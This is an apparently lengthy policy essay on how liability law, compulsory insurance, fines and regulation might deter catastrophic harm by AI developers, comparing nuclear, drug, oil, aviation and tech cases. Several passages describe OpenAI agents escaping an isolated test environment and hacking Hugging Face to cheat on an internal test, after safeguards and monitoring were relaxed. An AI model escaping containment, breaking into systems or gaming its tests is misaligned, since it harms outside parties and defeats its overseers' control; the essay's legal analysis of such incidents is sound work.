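INPO mostly relies on peer pressure, but it can also take its concerns to a company's board and the NRC. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which this led a utility's two top executives to leave after INPO's warnings had gone unheeded. The utility was Philadelphia Electric, and the NRC had already shut its Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO's criticism carried more weight because the company needed the government's permission to restart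 the plant.

Trout considers the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO. The shared interest in a good reputation can also lead companies to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

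Shared financial liability did not produce this system by itself. Congress added the second layer of Price-Anderson in 1975, but the owners did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is evidence against relying on the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs to make frontier developers jointly liable for what one of them cannot pay, because the developers might do little to monitor each other until after the first disaster.

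### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law made a nuclear operator solely and strictly liable for an accident, without limit, but required it to have only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) of insurance or other security for a large plant. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, about 60 times the required security.

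TEPCO could not pay that much, and Tokyo depended on its electricity, so the government set up a body to provide the company with money for compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators would repay the money over decades. This arrangement resembled the second layer of Price-Anderson, but Japan created it only after the accident. In 2012 the government also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for control. TEPCO's shares lost about 90% of their value within three months, but its shareholders kept a stake in a company that would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

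Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives. A court acquitted all three in 2019. An appeals court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court did the same in March 2025 for the two executives still alive.

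Shareholders also sued, and in July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion (roughly $95 billion) for failing to prevent the disaster. An appeals court reversed the judgment in June 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami. Even if the judgment had stood, the executives could have paid only a tiny fraction of it, so their losses would have been limited to everything they owned.

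The American cap would have been higher for Fukushima than for an accident at one reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners and insurers would have to pay up to $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation. That is about half of the damage at Fukushima but far more than the security Japan required. Capped liability with secured funds can therefore serve victims better than unlimited liability without them, at least if the government would otherwise do nothing. It is less clear which deters accidents better, because unlimited liability puts all of a company's assets at risk, while the American system gives a company's competitors a reason to watch it.

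### Trout's plan for AI

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI, so he has an interest in AI insurance succeeding. His 2024 proposal, which closely follows the nuclear model, came before his papers listed that affiliation. He would apply special rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the kind of threat, such as an attack on critical infrastructure.

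The developer of the model would be strictly liable for such an event, so most arguments about whether it had taken care would be irrelevant. It would also be the only company liable, so victims would not have to work out whom to sue, which was a problem even in the Australian fitness class case. But cloud providers and companies that build agents would have less reason to be careful. Trout accepts this because he thinks the developer can usually prevent an accident most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous.

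The law would also cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Trout argues that a company can't pay more than its assets anyway, so a cap well above those assets, with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Doing less could be a benefit if some of what they do isn't worth the risk.

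Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a regular bill. Trout thinks this matters because the most successful developers may be the ones who most underestimate the danger. An executive who thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore the threat of damages but still has to pay the premium.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort for disasters too large for private insurers to cover. A developer would pay the government a fee before training any model above a certain size. If experts estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would cause a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. The developer would pay whether or not the disaster happened, so the fee could deter it from risking even a disaster that would leave nobody to collect damages.

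The chance is hard to estimate. If it were 1 in 100, the fee should be $10 billion, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the fee should be only $10 million. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward answers that were more common than the respondents predicted. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, honesty is each person's best strategy if they expect most others to be honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could leave out answers from a company's own experts when setting that company's fee.

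A fee makes developers more careful only if it depends on the risk they create. The government once charged nuclear operators for its own guarantee, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power. Trout notes that the owner therefore could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout prefers risk-based fees to Weil's punitive damages for near misses, which he thinks would give companies less clear guidance on what to fix.

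The fees could also help pay for safety research, which benefits every developer and which each would therefore prefer the others to fund. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government adds more to projects that several companies support. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one company gives $4 million, the project receives no public money. If four companies give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. Companies could abuse this by secretly agreeing to support each other's projects, so the government would have to watch for collusion.

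### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

In his December 2025 paper, Trout asks whether a bill of about $20 billion would bankrupt the leading AI companies. He chose this amount because he doubts commercial insurers could cover more for any one company, so it tests how much insurance could help. In his view, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if the disaster did not scare off investors.

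His figures are out of date. He valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. OpenAI has since sought funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both companies now look much better able to survive a $20 billion bill. But no developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and $20 billion of insurance would cover about 0.1% of the cost.

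Trout concludes that an inability to pay is not the main reason AI companies take too little care, which surprised him and contradicts his earlier work. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it fits BP and Boeing, which had enough money at stake and still skipped cheap precautions.

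He puts more weight on competition. Developers win customers by making their chatbots more accurate, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no clear advantage and may cause them to lose time to a rival. Overconfident founders make this worse. The industry's shared reputation does too, since a careless company would bear only part of the public backlash. Larger penalties would do little about these problems if executives thought falling behind was the greater threat to their company.

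### What would make insurers act as regulators

Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer checks what they do and can demand changes. Trout looks at when insurers have managed this, and finds several conditions that help:

- The insurer covers a few large policies. Industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million receive far more attention than small ones.
- It specialises in one industry, and preferably its policyholders own it.
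- It has few competitors, who might otherwise benefit from its safety research without paying for it.
- The companies it insures are strictly liable. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with common practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low.
- It recognises the danger in advance. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but few insurers had priced in anything like the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

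Nuclear insurance meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that sells the compulsory first layer, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after inspecting it. By 1981 its members' prices implied a serious accident about once per 400 years of running a reactor, while an official study had estimated once per 20,000 years. According to Trout, a later analysis of actual events showed the insurers' estimate was closer.

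He would apply the same conditions to AI by requiring only the leading developers to insure, only against named catastrophes, and for at least about $2 billion each. Policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harms from biological and other weapons. A developer could not meet the requirement by using an insurer it alone owned. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and if they refused, it could make insurance companies form a pool.

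The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for smaller policies covering such risks. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of OpenAI's reported revenue. A nuclear site pays an average of $1.5 million a year, or 0.3%, for its $500 million policy, so the price of AI coverage would include a large charge for uncertainty.

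But an insurer that can lose only $2 billion has limited reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster. Making the disaster one percentage point less likely would cut the insurer's expected loss by $20 million, the same amount a developer facing a $2 billion fine would save. The insurer might still demand the $500 million precaution from the earlier example, because the developer would pay for it and couldn't operate without insurance. A mutual insurer would be less likely to demand it, because the developers paying for it would also own the insurer.

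Mutual policing would also be harder for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each could benefit if an inspection delayed the other's next model. There are also fewer AI developers to share the cost. Splitting $15 billion among five of them would cost each $3 billion, or 16 days of OpenAI's revenue, compared with $158 million per nuclear reactor. This would make a rival's accident much more expensive for each developer, though it could discourage smaller companies from joining the industry.

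### Objections from cyber insurance

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners don't have to buy insurance for the worst accidents or pay for them afterwards. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money sooner than they might from an ordinary lawsuit. This defence is strongest for companies that couldn't pay more than the cap anyway. A $16 billion cap would protect Alphabet even though it could pay far more, which is presumably why Trout wants the cap for AI to be well above what the developers own.

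Insurers may also have too little information to judge an AI company's safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, make this objection in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). Companies have few reasons to publicise their failures, so the known AI incidents are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. The technology also changes so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to the next model's risks. Insurers may even avoid collecting details, because people suing their customers could obtain them.

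Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, shows that insurers may do little to reward companies for better security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but most insurers relied on questionnaires. As Schwarcz and Wolff point out, a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Insurers mostly set prices by revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium. Insurers then failed to anticipate a surge in 2019 and 2020 of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

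In 2022, ten years after the meeting, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should not wait that long with AI. They argue that only rules set in advance, such as compulsory tests, audits and reports of harm, are likely to substantially change how developers behave.

Defenders of insurance have some good replies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity, standard in industry. An insurer can require a precaution like this without knowing exactly how much risk it removes. Trout adds that even a crudely priced premium can discourage a company from releasing a model too widely if it rises the more the model is used. He also notes that nuclear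 insurers priced the risk well with very little data on losses.

Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison for AI because a reactor's design may stay much the same for decades, while developers release new AI models every few months. Cyber insurers' profits also don't prove that they improve safety. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but the industry's losses came to only 32% of its premiums that year, according to Trout. An insurer can stay profitable by excluding the worst risks and raising prices after a bad year, without making its customers safer.

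Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism is a stronger objection to ordinary AI insurance than to Trout's plan, which would replace many competing insurers with one specialist and forbid it to exclude catastrophes. But his plan needs much stronger liability law than any American state has passed for AI. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability would not make companies bear the costs they cause. An insurer has little reason to inspect a developer that would probably owe nothing for a disaster.

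### AI insurance in 2026

Businesses can buy insurance for some AI failures. An employee of Trout's company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, names the company as one of several start-ups working on dedicated AI cover, along with Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. The large traditional insurers Munich Re and Chubb also offer AI-related products. These mostly cover small and medium losses, such as those from a chatbot giving a customer false information.

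Other insurers are leaving AI out of their general policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for them to use from January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, tested generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk. The technology failed three and had difficulty meeting five more. According to CSIS, the worst problem is that insurers cannot see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist.

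There is even less cover for catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for any one claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against the disasters his plan is meant to cover. Anthropic's warning to investors about insuring AI catastrophes suggests this will not change unless a law requires such insurance.

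## What the cases have in common and what studies of deterrence find

A company might judge its legal risk by what happened to others. The table compares OpenAI's break-in with seven earlier cases of serious harm.

| Case | Harm | Fines | Damages and compensation | Halt | Individuals | New law or rule | Later weakening | Related failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massengill, 1937 | 105 deaths | $26,000 | Over $500,000 | FDA recovered the medicine | Owner pleaded guilty | 1938 | None; strengthened in 1962 | None known |
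| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | About 10,000 babies | None | 100 million marks, then public pensions | Maker withdrew the drug | Trial ended without a verdict | US, 1962 | Core rule still in force | None known |
| BP, 2010 | 11 deaths, 3.19 million barrels spilled | $7.3 billion | Tens of billions | Deepwater drilling, 5 months | One supervisor on probation | Safety rule, 2016 | 2019 | Texas City, 2005 |
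| TEPCO, 2011 | Over 150,000 people left home | None | Over $90 billion | Reactors across Japan, for years | Executives acquitted | 2011 and 2012 | Limit on reactors' age loosened, 2023 | None on this scale |
| Facebook, 2018 | Data on up to 87 million people | $5.1 billion by 2019; $25 billion ordered in 2026 | $725 million | None | Directors and executives settled | California, 2018 | None | New violations alleged, 2023 |
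| Boeing, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | $487 million (criminal) | Billions, partly confidential | MAX grounded, 20 months | Pilot acquitted; chief executive paid $1 million | 2020 | Exemption, 2022 | Panel blowout, 2024 |
| PG&E, 2018 | 85 deaths | $3.48 million | $25.5 billion promised | None | None | Wildfire fund, 2019 | Law itself capped repayments | San Bruno, 2010 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No known injuries | None yet | None yet | OpenAI's own pauses | None | Bills only | – | New escape, September 2026 |

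The fine was rarely the largest cost. PG&E's bankruptcy plan promised wildfire claimants about 7,300 times its criminal fine, and the grounding cost Boeing 38 times as much as its two criminal fines together. Facebook was the exception, because until 2026 its largest cost was a fine, about seven times what its users won. Few users could prove they had lost much, whereas a burnt house or a dead relative is an obvious loss. An AI disaster that killed many people would therefore probably cost the developer far more in damages than in fines, if the victims could show who was responsible.

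BP, PG&E, TEPCO and Boeing all faced more than fines and new laws. The forecast that a company will face only these fits Facebook best. Such a response can be enough, since a trivial fine and a good law protected Americans from the next dangerous drug. The forecast is nearly right about individuals, because a few pleaded guilty or settled civil claims but nobody went to prison.

### When a disaster produces a law

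Congress acted eight months after the last elixir death, 11 months after thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany and 21 months after the second MAX crash. California created its wildfire fund eight months after the Camp Fire. But regulators took six years to issue the main offshore drilling rule, and Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy law.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examines why disasters differ in this way. He uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. In his account, such an event gives groups that already wanted change a chance to promote their proposals, and puts defenders of the existing rules at a disadvantage. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a long stalemate in Congress over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution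 Act followed in 1990. Earthquakes also tended to help reformers, because scientists and engineers were already organised to press for safer buildings. Hurricanes helped less, partly because no comparable group was ready to press for change.

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) adds that a new law does not prove anyone learned from the event. Legislators may just pass whatever proposal was available, as Congress did after thalidomide.

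Draft AI laws and organised campaigners already exist, so a sudden disaster with an obvious cause could lead to legislation quickly. Harm that built up slowly, or that experts blamed on several companies, would be much less useful to reformers. The AI companies are also organised and would have their own bills ready.

What a law changes matters as much as how quickly it comes. Most of the laws in the table added duties to an activity that remained allowed by default. The two drug laws made companies satisfy a regulator before they could sell a new drug. That requirement has lasted, but officials later loosened the drilling rule, the deadline for Boeing and the Japanese limit on reactors' age. One possible reason is that removing a duty from a long list attracts little attention, whereas ending drug approval would mean openly letting companies sell untested medicines. Two drug laws are too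 few to establish a pattern, though.

### Whether famous cases mislead

Facebook, Boeing, BP and PG&E all failed again after the government had acted against them. These cases can't show whether punishment deters companies in general, because the table leaves out companies that avoided a disaster out of fear of the law. A fair test has to include ordinary companies and ordinary offences.

The broadest review of this research is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending. They grouped similar studies and averaged their results. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning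 that chance alone would rarely produce them.

The table gives their averages for studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Some studies measured a correlation, which runs from –1 to 1, and others measured the difference between two groups of companies in standard deviations.

| Measure | Results averaged | Average effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
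| Laws | 5 | 0.02 (difference) | Marginally |
| Punishments | 10 | 0.08 (correlation) | No |
| Punishments | 5 | 0.20 (difference) | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 8 | 0.87 (difference) | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | –0.06 (correlation) | No |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.11 (correlation) | Yes |

Only combined measures consistently reduced offending, by individuals as well as companies. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.11, which means that differences in enforcement accounted for about 1% of the variation in offending. Results for regulatory policy depended on how researchers measured it, and Simpson and colleagues found no consistent effect for punishments alone.

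These results only weakly support the idea that punishment works, but they are not good evidence that it fails. Most of the averages came from fewer than ten results, and the plausible range for one of them ran from a large reduction in offending to a large increase. Regulators also tend to inspect and fine the worst companies most, so a comparison at a single point in time can link more enforcement with more offending even if enforcement reduces offending. Better research would not necessarily find more deterrence, though, because studies with weaker designs generally reported stronger effects, as did older studies.

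*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later analysis of 80 results from 58 studies, reached similar conclusions. It found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though the effect was not consistent. Combined measures again deterred consistently. The two analyses are not independent, because Schell-Busey also worked on the Campbell review. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on the later analysis, finds its conclusions credible within the limits of the data and stresses the value of more inspections, which make companies more likely to be caught.

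Little of this evidence concerns catastrophes. Nearly half of the results in the Campbell review were about environmental offences and 30% about financial ones. Consumer safety accounted for 0.6%, which appears to be a single result. Companies can also learn how much carelessness costs them from repeated small penalties for pollution, but an AI developer would have no such experience before its first disaster.

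The finding about inspections probably applies best to AI companies, since an inspector can discover poor monitoring before an agent escapes because of it. The AI laws make little use of inspections. Even the audits in Illinois will mostly check whether developers kept their own promises.

### Whom a company has to hurt to lose business

Customers and investors also punish companies, and in some industries they matter more than the law does. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. They estimated the loss of reputation by taking the fall in the company's market value and subtracting the parts that corrected accounts and legal costs could explain. This loss was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties,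 or roughly $176 million per company. Investors expected the company to sell less and pay more to borrow and do business.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell around the first press report of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost. Investors apparently expected the company to pay the penalty and lose little else. The study used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had figures for the fines in 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

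Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They found smaller falls in share prices and, as before, no significant loss of reputation on average. So if legal penalties for pollution are too low, reputational losses in the market do not make up the difference.

This is probably because customers and investors punish harm to themselves more than harm to strangers. A bank that relied on a company's false accounts will charge that company more for its next loan. When a paint factory pollutes a river, its customers usually do not live downstream, and the paint is as good as before.

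An AI developer whose chatbot leaked its customers' secrets would harm the people who pay it, and many of them would leave. If the chatbot instead helped a terrorist make a pathogen, most victims would not be customers, and customers might still find it the best tool for writing code. The break-in at Hugging Face also mostly affected an outsider. Two months after disclosing it, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which suggests it expected investors to forgive the incident.

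A real catastrophe could provoke a stronger reaction. Most of the 478 violations were far smaller than Deepwater Horizon, after which BP's shares lost more than half their value. Customers might also see harm to strangers as a warning, since an agent that attacks another company's computers could attack theirs. AI developers depend heavily on outside investors, so a developer that had misled investors about its safety could face the same rise in financing costs as a company that had falsified its accounts.

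Customers also need an alternative to switch to. Chen, Su and colleagues set out the argument that competition makes misconduct more expensive, because customers and staff can leave easily and rivals can take advantage of a scandal. Facebook's users had no similar network that their friends also used, and its share price soon recovered. Businesses can switch AI models more easily, at least until they have built their own systems around one. But competition only rewards care that customers can see, and they can judge a model's speed and accuracy much more easily than its chance of causing a disaster.

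### Companies that offend again

The US government publishes detailed figures on burglary and murder but does not measure corporate crime. Researchers therefore rely on data about the companies that prosecutors catch.

In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) found that the Justice Department had made 535 settlements like Boeing's, which let companies avoid conviction, since 1992. It later took new criminal action against 38 of the companies, and 25 of these pleaded guilty to a later crime. Prosecutors penalised a company for breaking its agreement in only seven cases, extending the agreement in four and prosecuting the company in three.

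The 38 companies accounted for 78 of the agreements. If each of the other 457 was with a different company, then about 8% of companies with an agreement faced another criminal case. That figure is much less alarming than the report's title suggests, although it leaves out crimes that nobody discovered or that prosecutors chose to ignore. More worryingly, 12 of the 38 faced a new case before their previous agreement had expired, and prosecutors did not hold any of them to account for the apparent breach.

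Repeat offenders are usually large companies. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, looked at public companies that prosecutors charged more than once between 2001 and 2018. On average, their fines were twice as large as those of one-time offenders, but much smaller relative to company size. Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offending rose steeply, and they concluded that fines alone are unlikely to deter companies enough.

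Some of this pattern would appear even if fines worked equally well on every company. A company with 200,000 employees has more people who might commit a crime than one with 200, and a company first charged in 2002 had much more time to be charged again by 2018 than one first charged in 2016. To measure crime itself, Lund and Sarin used complaints from consumers, tips from whistleblowers and banks' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders. All three rose during the 2010s, but they acknowledge that people may have become more willing to report.

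Research on pollution penalties supports the point that fines burden large companies less. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found no significant relation between a company's size and its legal penalties, and took this as evidence against the view that large companies get off lightly. But the same penalty is a much smaller burden for a giant company than for a small one. They could also explain very little of the variation in penalties, which makes it hard for any company to plan around them.

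*Sanctioning corporate crime* covers the 50 US companies with the highest revenue from 2016 to 2020. Across all kinds of violations, they averaged about 12 a year, and all 50 were repeat offenders. Many of these violations are minor, and no company with hundreds of sites could avoid them all. But they suggest that the largest companies treat some fines as a routine expense.

Whether a conviction works better than a settlement is uncertain. Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023) compares changes in the conduct of public companies that settled criminal cases between 2003 and 2018 with changes at other companies. Those with deferred or non-prosecution agreements were less likely to face another prosecution or an SEC case over their accounts, but more likely to break other regulations than companies that had pleaded guilty. Shirley cites a study by Gallo and colleagues that found companies committed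 fewer violations while an outside monitor was watching them and more after the monitor left.

Prosecutors decide which companies get a deal, so those companies may have differed from others from the start. Prosecutors may also be reluctant to charge them again. The result about monitors is easier to apply to AI. Prosecutors often supervise a company for two or three years, during which a frontier developer might release several generations of models. Supervision would have to last as long as the company kept building more dangerous systems.

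US prosecutors have recently become more lenient towards companies that report their own misconduct. Under a policy the Justice Department revised in May 2025, these companies can avoid prosecution if they also cooperate and fix the problem, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) describes. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 74 resolutions of corporate criminal cases in 2025, down from 104 in 2024, in its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update*, though it notes that complicated investigations always slow when the administration changes. Leniency could bring more AI near misses to light, but it would also reduce the penalty for the conduct that caused them.

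### When a delay costs more than the fine

Most of this research covers companies in established industries. A frontier developer is growing much faster and fears falling behind its rivals, so when a precaution takes time, the delay can cost it far more than the work itself.

A developer that takes in $70 billion a year and expects to double that within a year would receive about $101 billion over the next 12 months. If a safety check delayed its growth by one month, it would receive about $5.7 billion less. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, so a company that cared only about revenue would skip the check even if it were certain to be caught. The same delay might cost a company that was not growing almost nothing, because customers would keep paying for its existing products. Competition would increase the loss if customers moved to a rival during the delay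 and stayed there.

Damages can still outweigh the cost of delay. If the developer is worth $1.4 trillion and a disaster would ruin it, the check is worth its cost once it lowers the chance of ruin by about 0.4 percentage points. The threat of bankruptcy may deter a company racing its competitors when no existing fine would, as long as its executives believe the danger is that large.

Penalising managers instead of the company may not solve this. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2026) argue that enforcement often fails to stop companies from causing serious harm. They explain in a summary for ProMarket that when misconduct is profitable, the company can adjust its managers' pay so that a penalty no longer deters them. For instance, if a manager risked a $1 million fine for releasing a model early, a bonus for meeting the release date could more than make up for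 it. A company that gains more from being first can afford a larger bonus.

A forced halt is a more effective threat in a race. Stopping one developer for three months would cost it revenue and let its rivals overtake it, which is what its executives fear. The rivals would gain from the halt, however, so it would not make them slow down unless they expected the same treatment. Halting every developer, as the US government did with deepwater drilling, would deter less because the company at fault would not fall behind the others. But while the halt lasted, no developer would have to skip safety checks to keep up.

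## Strict liability and punitive damages for AI developers

The threat of bankruptcy can deter a developer that would ignore a fine, but victims can bankrupt a company only if they win in court. PG&E was strictly liable for the property damage from its fires, whereas victims of an AI disaster would probably have to prove that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who wants courts to punish near misses, would remove that requirement and make the awards much larger.

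### Why carelessness is hard to prove

In the July 2026 article *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil compares the AI agent's break-in with the same act by a human. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have owed damages however carefully it had hired and trained that person, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the rule does not apply. The federal law against hacking covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, and Congress wrote it with humans in mind.

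Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless and that this caused the break-in. It would have some advantages, because OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own, had described how it weakened their safeguards, and could afford to pay. Weil still expected fault to be hard to prove. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards, but a court might find the decision reasonable because testing a less restricted model has benefits.

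The case looks stronger now than it did in July. OpenAI has since admitted that it skipped monitoring that its own researchers considered important, and California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. A jury could understand these failures without knowing how to make an AI model safe. Negligence law may work well enough when a company skips a precaution its own staff wanted, but it is much weaker when the company follows standard industry practice and that practice is inadequate.

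In negligence cases, courts also tend not to consider whether a developer should have built a dangerous system in the first place. In AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, a victim could argue that a developer tested its model badly, but probably not that the developer should never have built it.

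Clearer rules would help victims, because courts can treat violating a safety regulation as negligence in itself. But the state AI laws mostly let developers choose their own precautions, so they contain few such rules.

### What the chatbot lawsuits test

Victims can also sue under product liability law. This liability is called strict, but a victim who alleges a defective design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI system, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably do what their developers intend. Product liability also normally requires a commercial seller, so it may not cover a model that escapes from its developer's tests.

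Lawsuits over chatbots are testing how far these rules apply to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, and the court let a product liability claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Her claims against the chatbot's creator include defective design, negligence and public nuisance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Because she did not sue the users, the court may have to decide what a developer owes to people harmed by others' use of its product.

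AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, say the law is generally thought not to cover text and images that a company's own model produces. They add that one of the suits against AI companies was settled, which leaves the legal questions open. In December 2025, the product liability blogger Bexis (2025) pointed out that no court had decided whether a chatbot's maker was liable.

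### Treating AI development like blasting

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main paper on the subject, gives the test for an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies.

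Training frontier models is uncommon, although using them is not. The break-in also suggests that reasonable care may not be enough to prevent such incidents. Weil notes that OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and isolated the test environment, but the agents escaped anyway. If the isolation was careless, as California alleges, the incident is weaker evidence that reasonable care is not enough.

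The harm is less obviously foreseeable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* contrasts AI with dynamite, which causes harm within predictable limits. But a developer that publishes a framework for preventing catastrophes can hardly claim that nobody foresaw one, even if it could not predict the details. The requirement of physical harm may be a bigger obstacle. The attack on Hugging Face exposed data and passwords but injured nobody, so a judge who applied the test literally might still require proof of negligence. Strict liability would fit much better if agents shut down a power grid and hospital patients died.

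Strict liability would make developers pay for the risk that remains after they have taken every standard precaution, giving them a reason to invent better ones or delay a release. They might still pay too little for deaths because, as Weil points out, American courts generally do not count the value of a life to the person who lost it.

Weil considers this a modest change for courts, but he thinks judges are unlikely to make it unless they become much more worried about AI. His prediction fits Calo's doubts.

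Bills in Rhode Island and New York take another approach. Weil explains that they would apply when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a human did it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful.

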